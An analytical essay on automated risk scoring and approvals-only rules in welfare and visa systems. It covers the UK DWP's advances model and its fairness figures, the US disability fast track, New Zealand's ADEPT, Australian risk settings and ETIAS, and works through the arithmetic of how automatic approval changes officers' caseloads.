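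The department is also testing a model that would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a check on whether claimants are receiving the right amount. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a spokesperson promised that decisions in these reviews "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". The promise covers more than refusals, because a review can lead the department to reduce or end an existing payment, but it does not cover the selection of claims. Selected claimants must supply evidence and attend an interview, yet the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

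The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break an eligibility rule. *Can the DWP really check your bank account?*, Flanagan's guide for the consumer organisation Which?, gives the example of a Universal Credit claimant with more than £16,000 in savings. The bank passes on the person's name, date of birth and account details, and the department then makes its own enquiries. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, which announced the first use of the power, the department promised that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

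Flanagan describes the limit on this power as a promise not to decide entitlement on the bank's information alone. That promise requires further evidence but not a human decision. The department could satisfy the wording by running the bank's flag through a second automated check and then stopping the benefit, although it says it will apply its standard investigative procedures. The assurances about AI also leave out ordinary software, such as the program that calculates each month's award, and none of them clearly covers suspending a claim while staff check it.

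### What staff know when they decide

Two safeguards are meant to prevent staff from following the model. Staff do not see the score and do not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in control cases, some of which the model rated as low risk. An employee who opens Denise's file therefore should not be able to tell whether the model rated her request as high risk.

The control cases also let the department measure how staff respond. In 2024–25, staff were 2.9 times as likely to decline a request that the model had rated high risk as one in the control sample. If they had refused everything, or a fixed share at random, the two rates would have been about equal. Staff must have been responding to differences between the files, which is good evidence that they were not refusing referrals automatically. Canada's immigration department has not published a comparable result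 for the visitor visa files it sends for full review.

The department writes that it made the control sample by combining random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It presumably sampled the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results, so that the control sample represented all the requests the model scored. If half the control sample had come from each group, the ratio could not have reached 2.9, except by chance. For example, if staff declined 30% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones, they would decline 15% of the mixed sample, giving a ratio of 2, and any refusals of low-risk requests would lower the ratio.

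If so, and if the model rates only a small share of requests as high risk, staff declined low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones. The department normally pays low-risk requests without staff review. Either some of the low-risk requests that staff declined would have been wrongly paid under that system, or staff were refusing honest people, and the comparison cannot show which.

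The ratio of 2.9 also doesn't rule out a general suspicion of referred files. Staff do not see the score, but they know that the request was selected for review. If this made them more likely to refuse both high-risk and control cases, the ratio could stay the same while wrongful refusals increased. To detect this effect, the department would have to put similar requests into ordinary work, where staff had no reason to think the requests had been selected, and compare the refusal rates.

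The model and the staff may also make the same mistakes, as in Canada, because the department feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model. For example, if staff distrust claimants who have recently changed address, the model may learn to flag them, and an employee who refused after a glance at the address would help produce a ratio well above 1. The blinded comparison is therefore better evidence that staff do not defer to the model than that they do not rush.

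### When a referral counts as correct

In the fairness assessment, the department counts a high-risk referral as correct if an employee then declines the payment. It also describes these requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". Because the department uses staff decisions to define which referrals are correct, this measure cannot test whether those decisions are right.

Suppose the model flags 100 requests and staff decline 30, including 10 from honest claimants who could not find the documents in time. The department would record 30 correct referrals, although only 20 of those were fraudulent. If staff became stricter and wrongly declined another 10, the department would record 40, and the model would appear to have improved. Retraining on these results would teach the model to flag more people like the 20 honest claimants.

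The department could test its refusals by having other staff decide a sample of them again without knowing the first result. It could also count how many of the people it refused later proved that they had described their circumstances accurately. Neither check would be perfect, but both would provide evidence independent of the original decision.

The published figures also leave out the proportion of flagged requests that staff refuse. A ratio of 2.9 could mean refusal rates of 29% for high-risk requests and 10% for the control sample, or 2.9% and 1%. The difference matters to honest claimants because a lower refusal rate means the model flags more requests that staff go on to approve. In December 2025 the department's top official told Parliament that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*), or about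 2,300 a year. At a refusal rate of 29%, the model would have flagged about 8,000 requests a year, and staff would have approved 5,700 of them. At 2.9%, it would have flagged about 80,000, and staff would have approved 78,000. The department does not disclose how widely it uses the model, saying that this could help fraudsters.

Its main evidence that honest claimants come to little harm is that the median payment delay for flagged requests that staff approve is one day, the same as for requests held up by other fraud controls. Many claimants could still wait much longer. If 60 claimants wait one day and 40 wait ten, the median is one day but the average is 4.6 days. The figure also excludes honest claimants whom staff refuse. Even a day's delay can matter to someone who asked for an advance because she had no money for food.

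### Age and nationality

The department analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results, because it thought publication would make the model less effective. In June 2025 it privately briefed members of the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines government spending. The assessment it published the following month covers April 2024 to March 2025.

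The figures in the table are relative likelihoods. A figure of 2 in the second column means the model was twice as likely to flag a request from that group as one from the comparison group. The third column compares how often staff declined the requests the model had flagged.

| Group and comparison | Likelihood that the model flagged a request | Likelihood that staff declined a flagged request |
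|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34, compared with 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54, compared with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over, compared with 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

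The model was therefore 2.8 times as likely to flag a request from someone of Denise's age as one from someone aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to decline it. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups. The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over is less reliable because they made up only 0.1% of the data. People of that age can receive Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits.

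Of the requests the model flagged, staff declined a smaller share from people aged 55 to 65 than from those aged 35 to 44, and so approved a larger share. The older group was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to have a request delayed and then approved. By the same reasoning, non-UK nationals were at least about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals. These minimums hold whatever the actual refusal rates were.

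The nationality result is harder to interpret. The department treats it as an inconsistency because the model flagged non-UK nationals more often but staff did not decline a larger share of their flagged requests. A defender of the model could argue that it treats both groups equally if staff decline their flagged requests at the same rate, since a flagged Polish claimant is then as likely to be declined as a flagged British one. That argument holds only if staff judge both groups equally well. If they wrongly reject foreign documents more often, for example, the equal rates would conceal a model that flags foreign nationals on weaker evidence.

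The department was too generous in calling the result for couples "good" because the model flagged them less often and staff also declined their flagged requests less often. Staff were only about a quarter as likely to decline a flagged request from a couple as one from a single claimant, almost the same gap as for people aged 66 and over. The model may therefore have been flagging couples on poor grounds, even though it flagged them less often. Refusal rates can differ between groups even when a model applies one threshold accurately, so the gap does not prove a fault, but the department should have given it the same attention as the results for older people.

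Age was the only one of nine legally protected characteristics that the department tested. For the others it relied on an optional questionnaire, which too few of the flagged claimants had answered to meet the department's 70% minimum. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. The department's finding of "minimal concerns" therefore covers much less than it appears to, although missing data on race or disability is not evidence of bias. Campaigners sometimes claim too much as well. The Administrative Fairness Lab said that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures for the advances model support this for age and nationality, but the model was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness. The figures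 do not settle the question for disabled people, because reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. It was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens covered by the Brexit agreements face no increased risk of disadvantage (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

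A model that does not use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often, because their claims may share other features that the model associates with fraud, such as a short work history in Britain. The IMA's conclusion could still be right, since the published figure groups EU citizens with all other foreign nationals and the model may flag the others more. But some of the evidence behind the decision was classified, and the public summary does not explain how the IMA reconciled its conclusion with the figure of 2.27.

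In the fairness assessment, the department committed to retraining the model and analysing it again. Trendall understood that details of the retraining would appear in an effectiveness assessment during 2026. The department sent that assessment to Parliament in a letter of 10 July, which the Public Accounts Committee published on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The age and nationality figures above describe the model before the promised retraining.

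### How much the model saves

The 7,000 rejections directly saved less than £5 million over three years, according to Schofield. The National Audit Office reports the department's estimate of £4.4 million for 2022–23 to 2024–25. Nobody can compare these savings with the cost of the model, because the department cannot separate that cost from its other spending on data analytics.

The saving comes to about £630 for each rejected request. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each, so it seems to count roughly the whole of each rejected advance as saved. That is reasonable for a fraudster who would never have repaid the money, but wrong for an honest claimant, who would have repaid it from her later benefit. Wrongful refusals therefore inflate the estimated savings as well as the model's apparent accuracy.

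The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. If the cost was £60 million, the model's direct savings of less than £1.7 million a year would be under 3% of the remaining losses. The department also credits the model with helping to more than halve the scale of the problem. However, the estimated range in 2021–22 was £20 million to £85 million, so the midpoint has fallen by about 43%. The fall exceeds half only if the comparison starts earlier, such as with the losses of 2018 to 2020, which the department measured using a narrower definition of fraud.

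Schofield argued that improvements across the department's controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud than the model had stopped directly. This is plausible, since fraudsters who expect a check may not apply. But the department has no programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and infers the amount of fraud from its wider statistics. The model's control sample could provide a rough estimate, because it includes randomly chosen requests that staff have reviewed. The department has not published the refusal rate in that sample.

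Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's colleagues that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Her objection is serious because the department justifies the burden on flagged claimants partly by the size of the fraud and the model's effectiveness. But the model should be compared with other ways of checking requests. Staff who reviewed randomly chosen requests would decline about a third as many as they do with the model, for the same effort, and a return to compulsory appointments would burden every honest claimant. The department could defend the model on those grounds if it disclosed how many people the model flags.

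Davies (2026), who heads the National Audit Office, found in *Report on Accounts* that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending on the benefit in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26. Most of the fall came from reductions in fraud about earnings, such as self-employed people declaring too little income. Davies does not discuss the advances model, and the fall is not evidence that the model works.

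### The cost of wrong approvals

The fraud that led to these controls shows the risk of paying quickly with too few checks. In July 2018 the department began letting people request an advance online when they claimed Universal Credit. By March 2020 it suspected nearly 100,000 claimants of obtaining an advance fraudulently, at a cost of £100 million to £150 million. The National Audit Office estimated that there could have been nearly 50,000 more cases, according to Say (2020) in *Online applications 'increased universal credit fraud'*, an article for the public-sector technology news site UKAuthority.

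These losses weaken the assumption that a wrong approval does little harm. One wrong advance costs a few hundred pounds, but a weakness in an automatic system lets many people obtain one before anyone notices. The department therefore had good reason to add checks. If it lowers the threshold for sending a request to review, the system stops more fraud but also pauses more honest requests.

Approval can also leave an honest claimant in difficulty. Nearly a third of Universal Credit households are repaying advance debt, according to *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Child Poverty Action Group. Most of these advances were presumably correct under the rules. The debt arises because claimants are given a loan to cover the five-week wait, so even a perfectly accurate model would not remove it.

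Claimants also risk having to repay Universal Credit itself, because the department can recover an overpayment even when its own mistake caused it. It normally deducts the money from the person's later benefit, or asks for repayment if the claim has ended. In 2025–26, according to Davies, official error caused overpayments of £1.1 billion across all benefits, more than 18 times the highest estimate for fraud and error on advances the year before. It also caused underpayments of £1.2 billion.

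The 2025 Act strengthened the department's powers of recovery, in some cases allowing it to take debts directly from people's bank accounts without a court order. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, which summarises the committee's report of February 2026, calls for an annual account of how often the department uses the new powers and with what effect. The committee also criticised the department for concentrating on the causes of fraud and error by claimants while doing less about its own mistakes.

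Errors in Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, show that claimants can be harmed without being refused anything. Flawed guidance led the department to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, and it wrongly pursued some of them for debt. The department expects to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to identify everyone affected.

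## The same rule in other visa and benefit systems

Several other governments use a version of the approvals-only rule. Australia and New Zealand let computers grant certain visas, the European Union plans to issue travel permits the same way, and the UK used automatic record checks to confirm the residence of EU citizens after Brexit. In the United States, a computer picks out disability claims that are likely to succeed, but staff decide all of them. Some applicants who do not qualify for the quick route in these systems only wait longer, while others also come under suspicion, usually because the system found something against them rather than just lacking proof in their favour.

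### A fast track for strong disability claims

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits, and state agencies make the medical decisions for it. According to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the administration has used a predictive model nationwide since February 2008 to screen new applications for claims that are highly likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available.

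The model cannot allow a claim; it can only flag it for earlier review. Koudou and Dely (2022) explain in *Quick Disability Determination Cases* that a state agency assigns a flagged case within one working day to an examiner experienced in priority work. Other cases may wait until staff are free. Examiners apply the same definition of disability to both, and a flagged claim can still be denied.

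Under the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), the regulation that governs the fast track, a flagged claim returns to the ordinary process if the examiner cannot allow it in full, or if the examiner and a medical consultant cannot settle a disagreement. The claimant loses priority but should still get the same assessment as without the model.

The Social Security Administration's staff manual section *Making the Determination in Compassionate Allowances (CAL) or Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* (2018) tells examiners to take a case off the fast track when "all claims in the case are denials". One case can contain two claims because a person may apply for both the insurance benefit and the means-tested one. The wording suggests that an examiner may already have decided to deny the claims before the case leaves the fast track. If so, removing the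 case changes its label without giving the claimant a second review.

In 2010 the Social Security Administration also began letting its own examiners allow a fast-track claim in full without a medical or psychological consultant, though a denial normally still needed one. Its regulations set this permission to expire on 28 December 2018. The manual issued that November instructs examiners to send the evidence to a consultant even when it supports a full allowance.

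Between fiscal years 2015 and 2020, the model flagged 6.3% to 7.4% of cases each year, or about 148,000 to 167,000. Koudou and Dely found that flagged cases took 25 to 27 days on average, while the rest took 92 to 113. Examiners finished more than 40% of flagged cases within ten days, but no more than 1.2% of the others.

The flag accounts for only part of that difference, because the model is designed to select claims whose evidence is easy to obtain, and many of these would have been quick without the flag. The agency could isolate the flag's effect by comparing claims that scored just above the threshold with claims that scored just below it, since their evidence should be about equally easy to collect.

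The number of flagged cases is partly an administrative choice. The agency aimed to flag 3.8% of cases in fiscal year 2009 and raised the target in steps to 6.5% by 2015, so a claim that was not flagged in the first year might have been flagged later even if the claimant's health was the same. Flagging also depends on how records are kept. According to the Social Security Administration's instructions to local offices, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model does not score cases kept entirely on paper, and staff must use abbreviations with caution because the software needs complete information about a claimant's conditions.

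None of this brings suspicion on anyone, but the extra time can matter a great deal. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. The model clearly identifies very sick people, but unflagged adult cases outnumbered flagged ones by almost 17 to 1. Most of the successful claimants who died within a year had therefore gone through the slow process, unless flagged claimants were more than about 2.3 times as likely as others to win benefits. The model could not have predicted all of these deaths, since some people became much sicker after applying.

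The slow process takes longer when the agency's backlog is larger. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports that pending disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000. The agency processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, so the remaining backlog equaled more than four months' work.

The Social Security Administration's *Fast Track Process Public Use Files* list the number and share of fast-track cases in each state for fiscal years 2010 to 2024. These totals also include cases that a separate process identifies from a list of severe diseases. The files do not include outcomes, and Koudou and Dely do not report how often examiners allowed flagged claims. Outsiders can therefore see how fast the process is, but cannot use these figures to check how often the model's predictions are right.

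### Residents without records

The UK's EU Settlement Scheme let EU citizens already living in the country keep their right to stay after Brexit. An applicant could enter a National Insurance number, and the computer searched the tax and benefit records linked to it for evidence of residence. Five years of continuous residence normally led to settled status, which is permanent. If the records covered all five years, the applicant did not have to send proof of residence. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, checked identity and criminal records separately, so the automatic finding decided only one condition, much like a positive eligibility determination in Canada.

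People with gaps in their records had to fill them with documents such as bank statements or tenancy agreements. Someone who had raised children on a partner's earnings, or worked for cash, could have lived in Britain for twenty years and left almost no trace in the tax data. They might also have few documents if the lease and bills were in a partner's name. The check required the most paperwork from the people least able to produce it, even though officers had no reason to treat a missing tax record as a sign of dishonesty.

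Under the scheme, an automatic approval could also leave an applicant worse off than a careful assessment would. Applicants whose records covered less than five years could accept pre-settled status, which is temporary, or send documents to prove that they qualified for permanent status. A woman with twenty years' residence but only two years of tax records might well have accepted the quicker offer and, without ever being refused, received less than she was entitled to.

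The applicant could at least learn the result of the check and respond to it, which is not the norm in British immigration decisions. Schwarzmann (2024), in *The Computer Says So*, writes that the Home Office does not routinely tell people when it uses automated tools in their cases. She is a lawyer who represents migrants, and the department had never notified any of her clients of such use, although it has used algorithms to detect sham marriages and to stream visa applications. She recommends that the UK ban automated refusals by binding regulation, which would go further than Canada's policy.

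### What New Zealand's ADEPT can decide alone

New Zealand's immigration service processes some visas with a system called ADEPT. It divides an application into separate checks, called activities, and either the computer or an officer completes each one. *Accredited Employer Work Visa* (Melville, 2022), a memo to a government data science review board, described the plan to use ADEPT for work visas. At the time, ADEPT already handled visitor visas and one phase of a residence programme.

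Under the terms of use for online applications, the system can approve a visa and set its conditions, but an immigration officer will always make a decision to decline. ADEPT can therefore grant a visa on its own if the immigration service decides that the application needs no manual assessment. The service also automatically approved requests for electronic travel authorities, as Canada does, if the traveller's declarations and the service's own records contained nothing adverse.

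However, automation was "not for the approval of work visa applications" but for parts of the process, Melville told the board. Staff had to check on every application that the job matched the post approved for the employer and that the worker had the skills, qualifications and experience for it. They also had to examine every foreign police certificate. ADEPT could complete the identity, health, character and risk checks, but only if nothing adverse turned up.

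Every work visa applicant is referred to an officer for the two compulsory checks, so the officer can't infer a problem from the referral alone. But ADEPT creates a health activity, for example, only when there is adverse information about the applicant's health, so an officer who sees one knows there is a problem to look into and what kind it is. This is fairer to the applicant than a general warning, because a doctor's letter can address a specific concern such as tuberculosis but not an unspecified "risk".

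The risk activity is closer to a general warning, which ADEPT creates when an applicant triggers a risk rule or has an alert against their name. The immigration service intended to add risk rules gradually as it collected more data. The memo also assured the board that data analytics would not be used in automated decision-making for these visas. Both statements can be true, because a risk rule that sends someone to an officer does not make a decision. The assurance therefore limits how the system approves people but not how it selects them for scrutiny.

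New Zealand planned some protection for the applicants it selected. Before declining an application, officers would ask the applicant to comment on any potentially damaging information, although Melville limited this step to people applying from inside the country. The service also planned to check the quality of a sample of all decisions, both manual and automated. Such a sample can reveal wrongful refusals, which Canada's checks on approved files cannot. New staff would have all their work checked until managers considered them competent.

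The planned monitoring included the numbers of approved and declined applications, processing times and, if possible, the share of activities that ADEPT completed alone. These figures would be more useful if the service separated applicants with a risk activity from the rest. The overall refusal rate could stay level while officers became harsher towards applicants with a risk activity and more lenient towards the others.

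### Australia's risk settings

Australia's Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News, a site that covers international education, in 2025 that it had used computers to help assess visa applications for more than 20 years. The computers check parts of an application against the criteria in migration law and can grant some types of visa, including student visas. An officer makes every refusal, which the department said "is never undertaken through computer-assisted processing".

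The assurance applies to refusing an application, and it did not prevent the department from unlawfully cancelling a visa by an automated process. It also does not cover what an officer receives from the computer before refusing. The Koala News pointed out that an officer might reason through the application or just trust a recommendation.

The department uses "risk settings", which are separate from the legal criteria, to decide how much scrutiny a caseload gets and whether computers help to process it. Suppose two students apply with equally good school results, savings and English scores, but the second belongs to a group that the department has placed under a stricter setting. The computer might grant the first student's visa while an officer examines the second student's application line by line, even though the second student has met the same criteria and done nothing to attract attention.

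A strict setting can be reasonable. If forged bank statements are common in one caseload, checking statements there will catch more fraud than spreading the same number of checks across all caseloads. But honest applicants then face stricter checks because of other people's forgeries, and they cannot answer a concern about their group. The department says it monitors and adjusts the settings closely, but it keeps the criteria secret.

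The settings also let the department slow down a whole caseload without refusing anyone. Education providers reported large swings in student visa outcomes and processing times in 2025. A change in settings could explain these swings, but so could application numbers, staffing or policy. Figures on automatic grants, officer grants and refusals under each setting would help outsiders tell these explanations apart, but the department's published answers contained none.

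### Matches and screening rules in the EU's travel permit

Travellers who can visit Europe without a visa will need a permit from ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, once it starts operating. They will fill in an online form and pay €20 for a permit that covers 30 countries and lasts up to three years. If the automatic checks produce no match, the system will issue the permit by itself. It will send applications with a match to staff, and national authorities will issue any refusals.

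The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) names four of the EU databases that the system will search. They cover visa applications, police and border alerts, border crossings, and the criminal convictions of people from outside the EU. A match can be serious or a mistake. Suppose that Daniel Reyes, a Brazilian engineer, has the same name and date of birth as a man whom Spain has banned from entering. An officer can compare their other details, see that they are different people, and issue the permit after a delay of a few days.

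Reyes would find it harder to clear himself if he matched a screening rule. Frontex, the EU's border agency, says the ETIAS Central Unit is responsible for the risk indicators and rules used to assess travellers for illegal immigration, security and epidemic risks. A traveller may match such a rule without appearing in any database. The *ETIAS Info Pack* says applicants will not have to provide medical information, so a rule about epidemics must presumably use something else, such as where a person lives. If Reyes matches because he lives in a certain region, proving that he is not the banned man will not help him.

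Frontex says that a guidance board will assess how ETIAS's application processing and screening rules affect fundamental rights. But according to Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, Frontex itself raised concerns about whether the system complies with data protection law, and the European Commission had not released guidance on the question. Statewatch also pointed to a pending judgment of the EU's Court of Justice as a source of uncertainty.

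According to AFAR's *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*, the EU promises on its official website to process most applications "within minutes", which implies that it expects to grant most permits automatically. Others may take up to four days, or 14 if staff ask for more documents and 30 if they request an interview, so a traveller who applies a week before a flight could miss it without being refused.

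ETIAS has not launched, so there are no results to assess yet. In February 2026 the *ETIAS Info Pack* listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among the media's mistakes and promised a launch in the last quarter of 2026. By August the EU had postponed the system indefinitely, according to the headline of Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reported that the Commission had confirmed it had not set a new date.

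Before the European Council met in October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote to member states that the system would launch in 2027. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, a Serbian report on the letter, adds that the Commission will choose the date once the necessary conditions are met. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reported in November that the system was not yet accepting applications. Poland was planning for it to start between April and June 2027.

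### Waiting longer or coming under suspicion

The five systems divide according to why an applicant misses the quick route. The table compares the reasons and their likely effects.

| System | Why a case misses the quick route | Does it bring suspicion? | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disability claims | The model does not rate it as an easy allowance, or the case is on paper | No | Part of a gap of 66 to 86 days between the averages |
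| EU Settlement Scheme | Tax and benefit records do not cover five years | Little, but the applicant must prove residence | The time needed to collect and submit documents |
| New Zealand work visas | Adverse information, an alert or a risk rule | Yes, usually on a specific point | No estimate in the 2022 plan |
| Australian visas | An unconfirmed criterion or a strict risk setting | Yes, if the setting is the reason | No estimate in the department's answers |
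| ETIAS | A database match or a screening rule | Yes | Up to 4 days, or as many as 30 with an interview |

The American system is the mildest partly because so few claims qualify for the fast track. An examiner who opens an unflagged claim knows only that it is among the roughly 93% that the model did not select, which is hardly a reason to doubt the claimant. If ETIAS works as planned, by contrast, most travellers will never reach an officer, so those who are not approved automatically will stand out.

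An officer should look closely at a traveller who appears to be under an entry ban, so the system needs to show the officer the match. The decision can still be fair if the officer treats the match as unconfirmed and the applicant has a chance to respond. New Zealand's health check can work this way, at least for people applying from inside the country. A student applying for an Australian visa under a strict risk setting is much less able to respond, because the department keeps the criteria secret and the concern may not be about anything the student did.

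## How automatic approval changes the cases left for officers

Automatic approval mostly removes deserving applicants from officers' caseloads and leaves nearly all the others. The typical file an officer sees is therefore harder and more likely to end in refusal. Automatic approval can still protect applicants, because fewer of them face an officer who might refuse them by mistake. Whether wrongful refusals rise or fall depends on how many deserving applicants the system approves and how officers treat those who remain.

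### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose a visa office has 100,000 applicants, of whom 70,000 are deserving, meaning that a careful full assessment would approve them. Officers used to decide every case, and they wrongly refused 10% of deserving applicants, or 7,000 people. The office then introduces a system that automatically approves 40,000 applicants, including 39,600 deserving ones. That leaves 60,000 cases for officers, 30,400 deserving and 29,600 undeserving. The share of their cases that officers should refuse has risen from 30% to 49%.

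If officers still wrongly refuse 10% of the deserving applicants they see, wrongful refusals fall from 7,000 to 3,040. The total would return to 7,000 only if that rate rose to 23%.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let e be the share of deserving applicants whom officers wrongly refused before automation, q the share they wrongly refuse in the queue, and a the share of deserving applicants whom the system approves. Wrongful refusals fall as long as

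q / e < 1 / (1 − a)

In the example, a is 39,600 / 70,000, or 57%, so the officers' error rate can rise to 2.3 times its old level before applicants as a whole are worse off. The formula does not include the number of undeserving applicants, so a queue full of them harms deserving applicants only if it changes how officers judge cases.

A broader system might approve 60,000 people, again with 1% of its approvals wrong. The queue would then hold 10,600 deserving applicants among 40,000, and officers should refuse 74% of the cases. Wrongful refusals would return to 7,000 only if officers refused two-thirds of the deserving applicants left. Wider automation therefore exposes fewer people to an officer's mistake, but it leaves them in a queue where a larger share of cases should be refused.

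### Where the old mistakes fell

The fall to 3,040 is correct only if officers used to make mistakes on easy and hard files equally often. They probably made most of their mistakes on the hard ones. Suppose they wrongly refused 1% of the 39,600 deserving applicants whom the system now approves, and 21.7% of the other 30,400. They would still have wrongly refused about 7,000 people in total, but automatic approval would prevent only 396 of those refusals.

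The office also has much less room for its error rate to rise. If the rate in the queue goes from 21.7% to 23%, the whole gain disappears. In general, the rise that cancels the gain equals the old error rate on the easy files multiplied by a / (1 − a), which is 1.3 percentage points here. Officers used to refuse 10% of deserving applicants overall and now refuse 21.7% of those they see, which a manager could easily misread as a change in how officers decide, although they are treating every file exactly as before.

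Canada's machine-learned rules probably resemble this less favourable version, because they select groups of applicants whom officers nearly always approved. At the 98% threshold in the Rao brothers' example, officers had refused at most 2% of each group. A system that approves 40,000 such people prevents at most 800 refusals, some of which may have been correct. The applicants get faster decisions, but few of them would have been refused by an officer.

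Automation may also save less time than it appears to. Suppose an easy file took an officer 5 minutes and a hard one 20. The 40,000 easy files then took up only a seventh of the officers' time. If the office keeps all its staff, officers can spend a little over 23 minutes on each remaining file. If it cuts their hours by 40% because the system now handles 40% of applications, they have only 14 minutes. This cut reduces the time for each hard file by 30%, even though it appears to match staff to workload.

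### Two groups in the same queue

Wrongful refusals can fall overall but rise for some applicants. Suppose that half of the 70,000 deserving applicants are returning visitors and half are first-time visitors. The system recognises returning visitors more easily, so it approves 28,000 of them but only 11,600 first-time visitors. Suppose also that the share of deserving applicants in the queue whom officers refuse rises from 10% to 20%.

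| Deserving applicants | Approved automatically | Left in the queue | Wrongly refused before | Wrongly refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 returning visitors | 28,000 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 1,400 |
| 35,000 first-time visitors | 11,600 | 23,400 | 3,500 | 4,680 |
| 70,000 in total | 39,600 | 30,400 | 7,000 | 6,080 |

The office could truthfully report 920 fewer wrongful refusals overall, even though first-time visitors receive 1,180 more. The formula gives each group a separate limit for the error rate in the queue. First-time visitors are worse off when the rate exceeds 15%, and returning visitors only when it exceeds 50%. Between 15% and 23%, wrongful refusals fall overall but rise for first-time visitors.

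The system may also be less accurate about some groups. In selective classification, a machine learning method, a model answers only the cases it is confident about and abstains from the rest. A system that can only approve is a one-sided version of this. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that the method can widen differences in accuracy between groups even while average accuracy improves, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the system was working well.

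In the visa example, 1% of automatic approvals are wrong, but the error rate could be 0.4% among returning visitors (100 mistakes) and 2.5% among first-time visitors (300 mistakes). This might happen if the model had learned that a letter from a large employer predicts approval, and such letters were genuine among returning visitors but often forged among first-time ones. The model would then approve applications with forged letters with high confidence. The office might respond by raising the confidence threshold for everyone, which would also send more of the honest first-time visitors to officers.

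*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a later survey, links the problem to misleading correlations of this kind. It reports that a model's accuracy when it has to answer every case strongly indicates how large the gap will become. It describes a remedy called group distributionally robust optimization, which focuses training on the group for which the model performs worst. Jones and colleagues found that selective classification can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before it starts abstaining.

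However, the system could be right about 99% of the people it approved in each group and still approve far fewer first-time visitors, so equal accuracy would not solve the problem in the table. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage, and the harm caused by abstaining, to future research. In a visa office, abstaining harms deserving applicants by sending them to an officer who may refuse them.

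### How people judge when the mix changes

In the example, officers ought to refuse 49 of every 100 cases they now see, up from 30. Psychologists have tested how such changes affect people's judgement, and their two main findings suggest opposite effects.

When people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a simulated X-ray of a bag, they are more likely to miss it if targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison had one condition in which few images contained a target, mostly 2–5%, and another in which about half did. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before they reported one, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other images did not reliably change.

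The same finding implies that when targets become common, people report them more readily, so they miss fewer and raise more false alarms. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes this as a change in starting point, where someone who expects many targets begins closer to deciding that a target is present. For an officer looking for applicants to refuse, a false alarm is a wrongful refusal. On this evidence, the error rate in the queue should rise.

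It is unlikely to rise as much as the search experiments suggest. Larger differences in the share of targets shifted judgement more, and the smallest difference Caruso and colleagues included was 25 percentage points, compared with 19 in the visa example. Small studies also tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found no increase in false alarms in any of its experiments, though participants made only about one to six per session, so a small increase may have gone undetected.

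Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, where people widened a category as its members became rarer. The researchers showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% for some of the students, who began to call purplish dots blue, including shades they had previously rejected.

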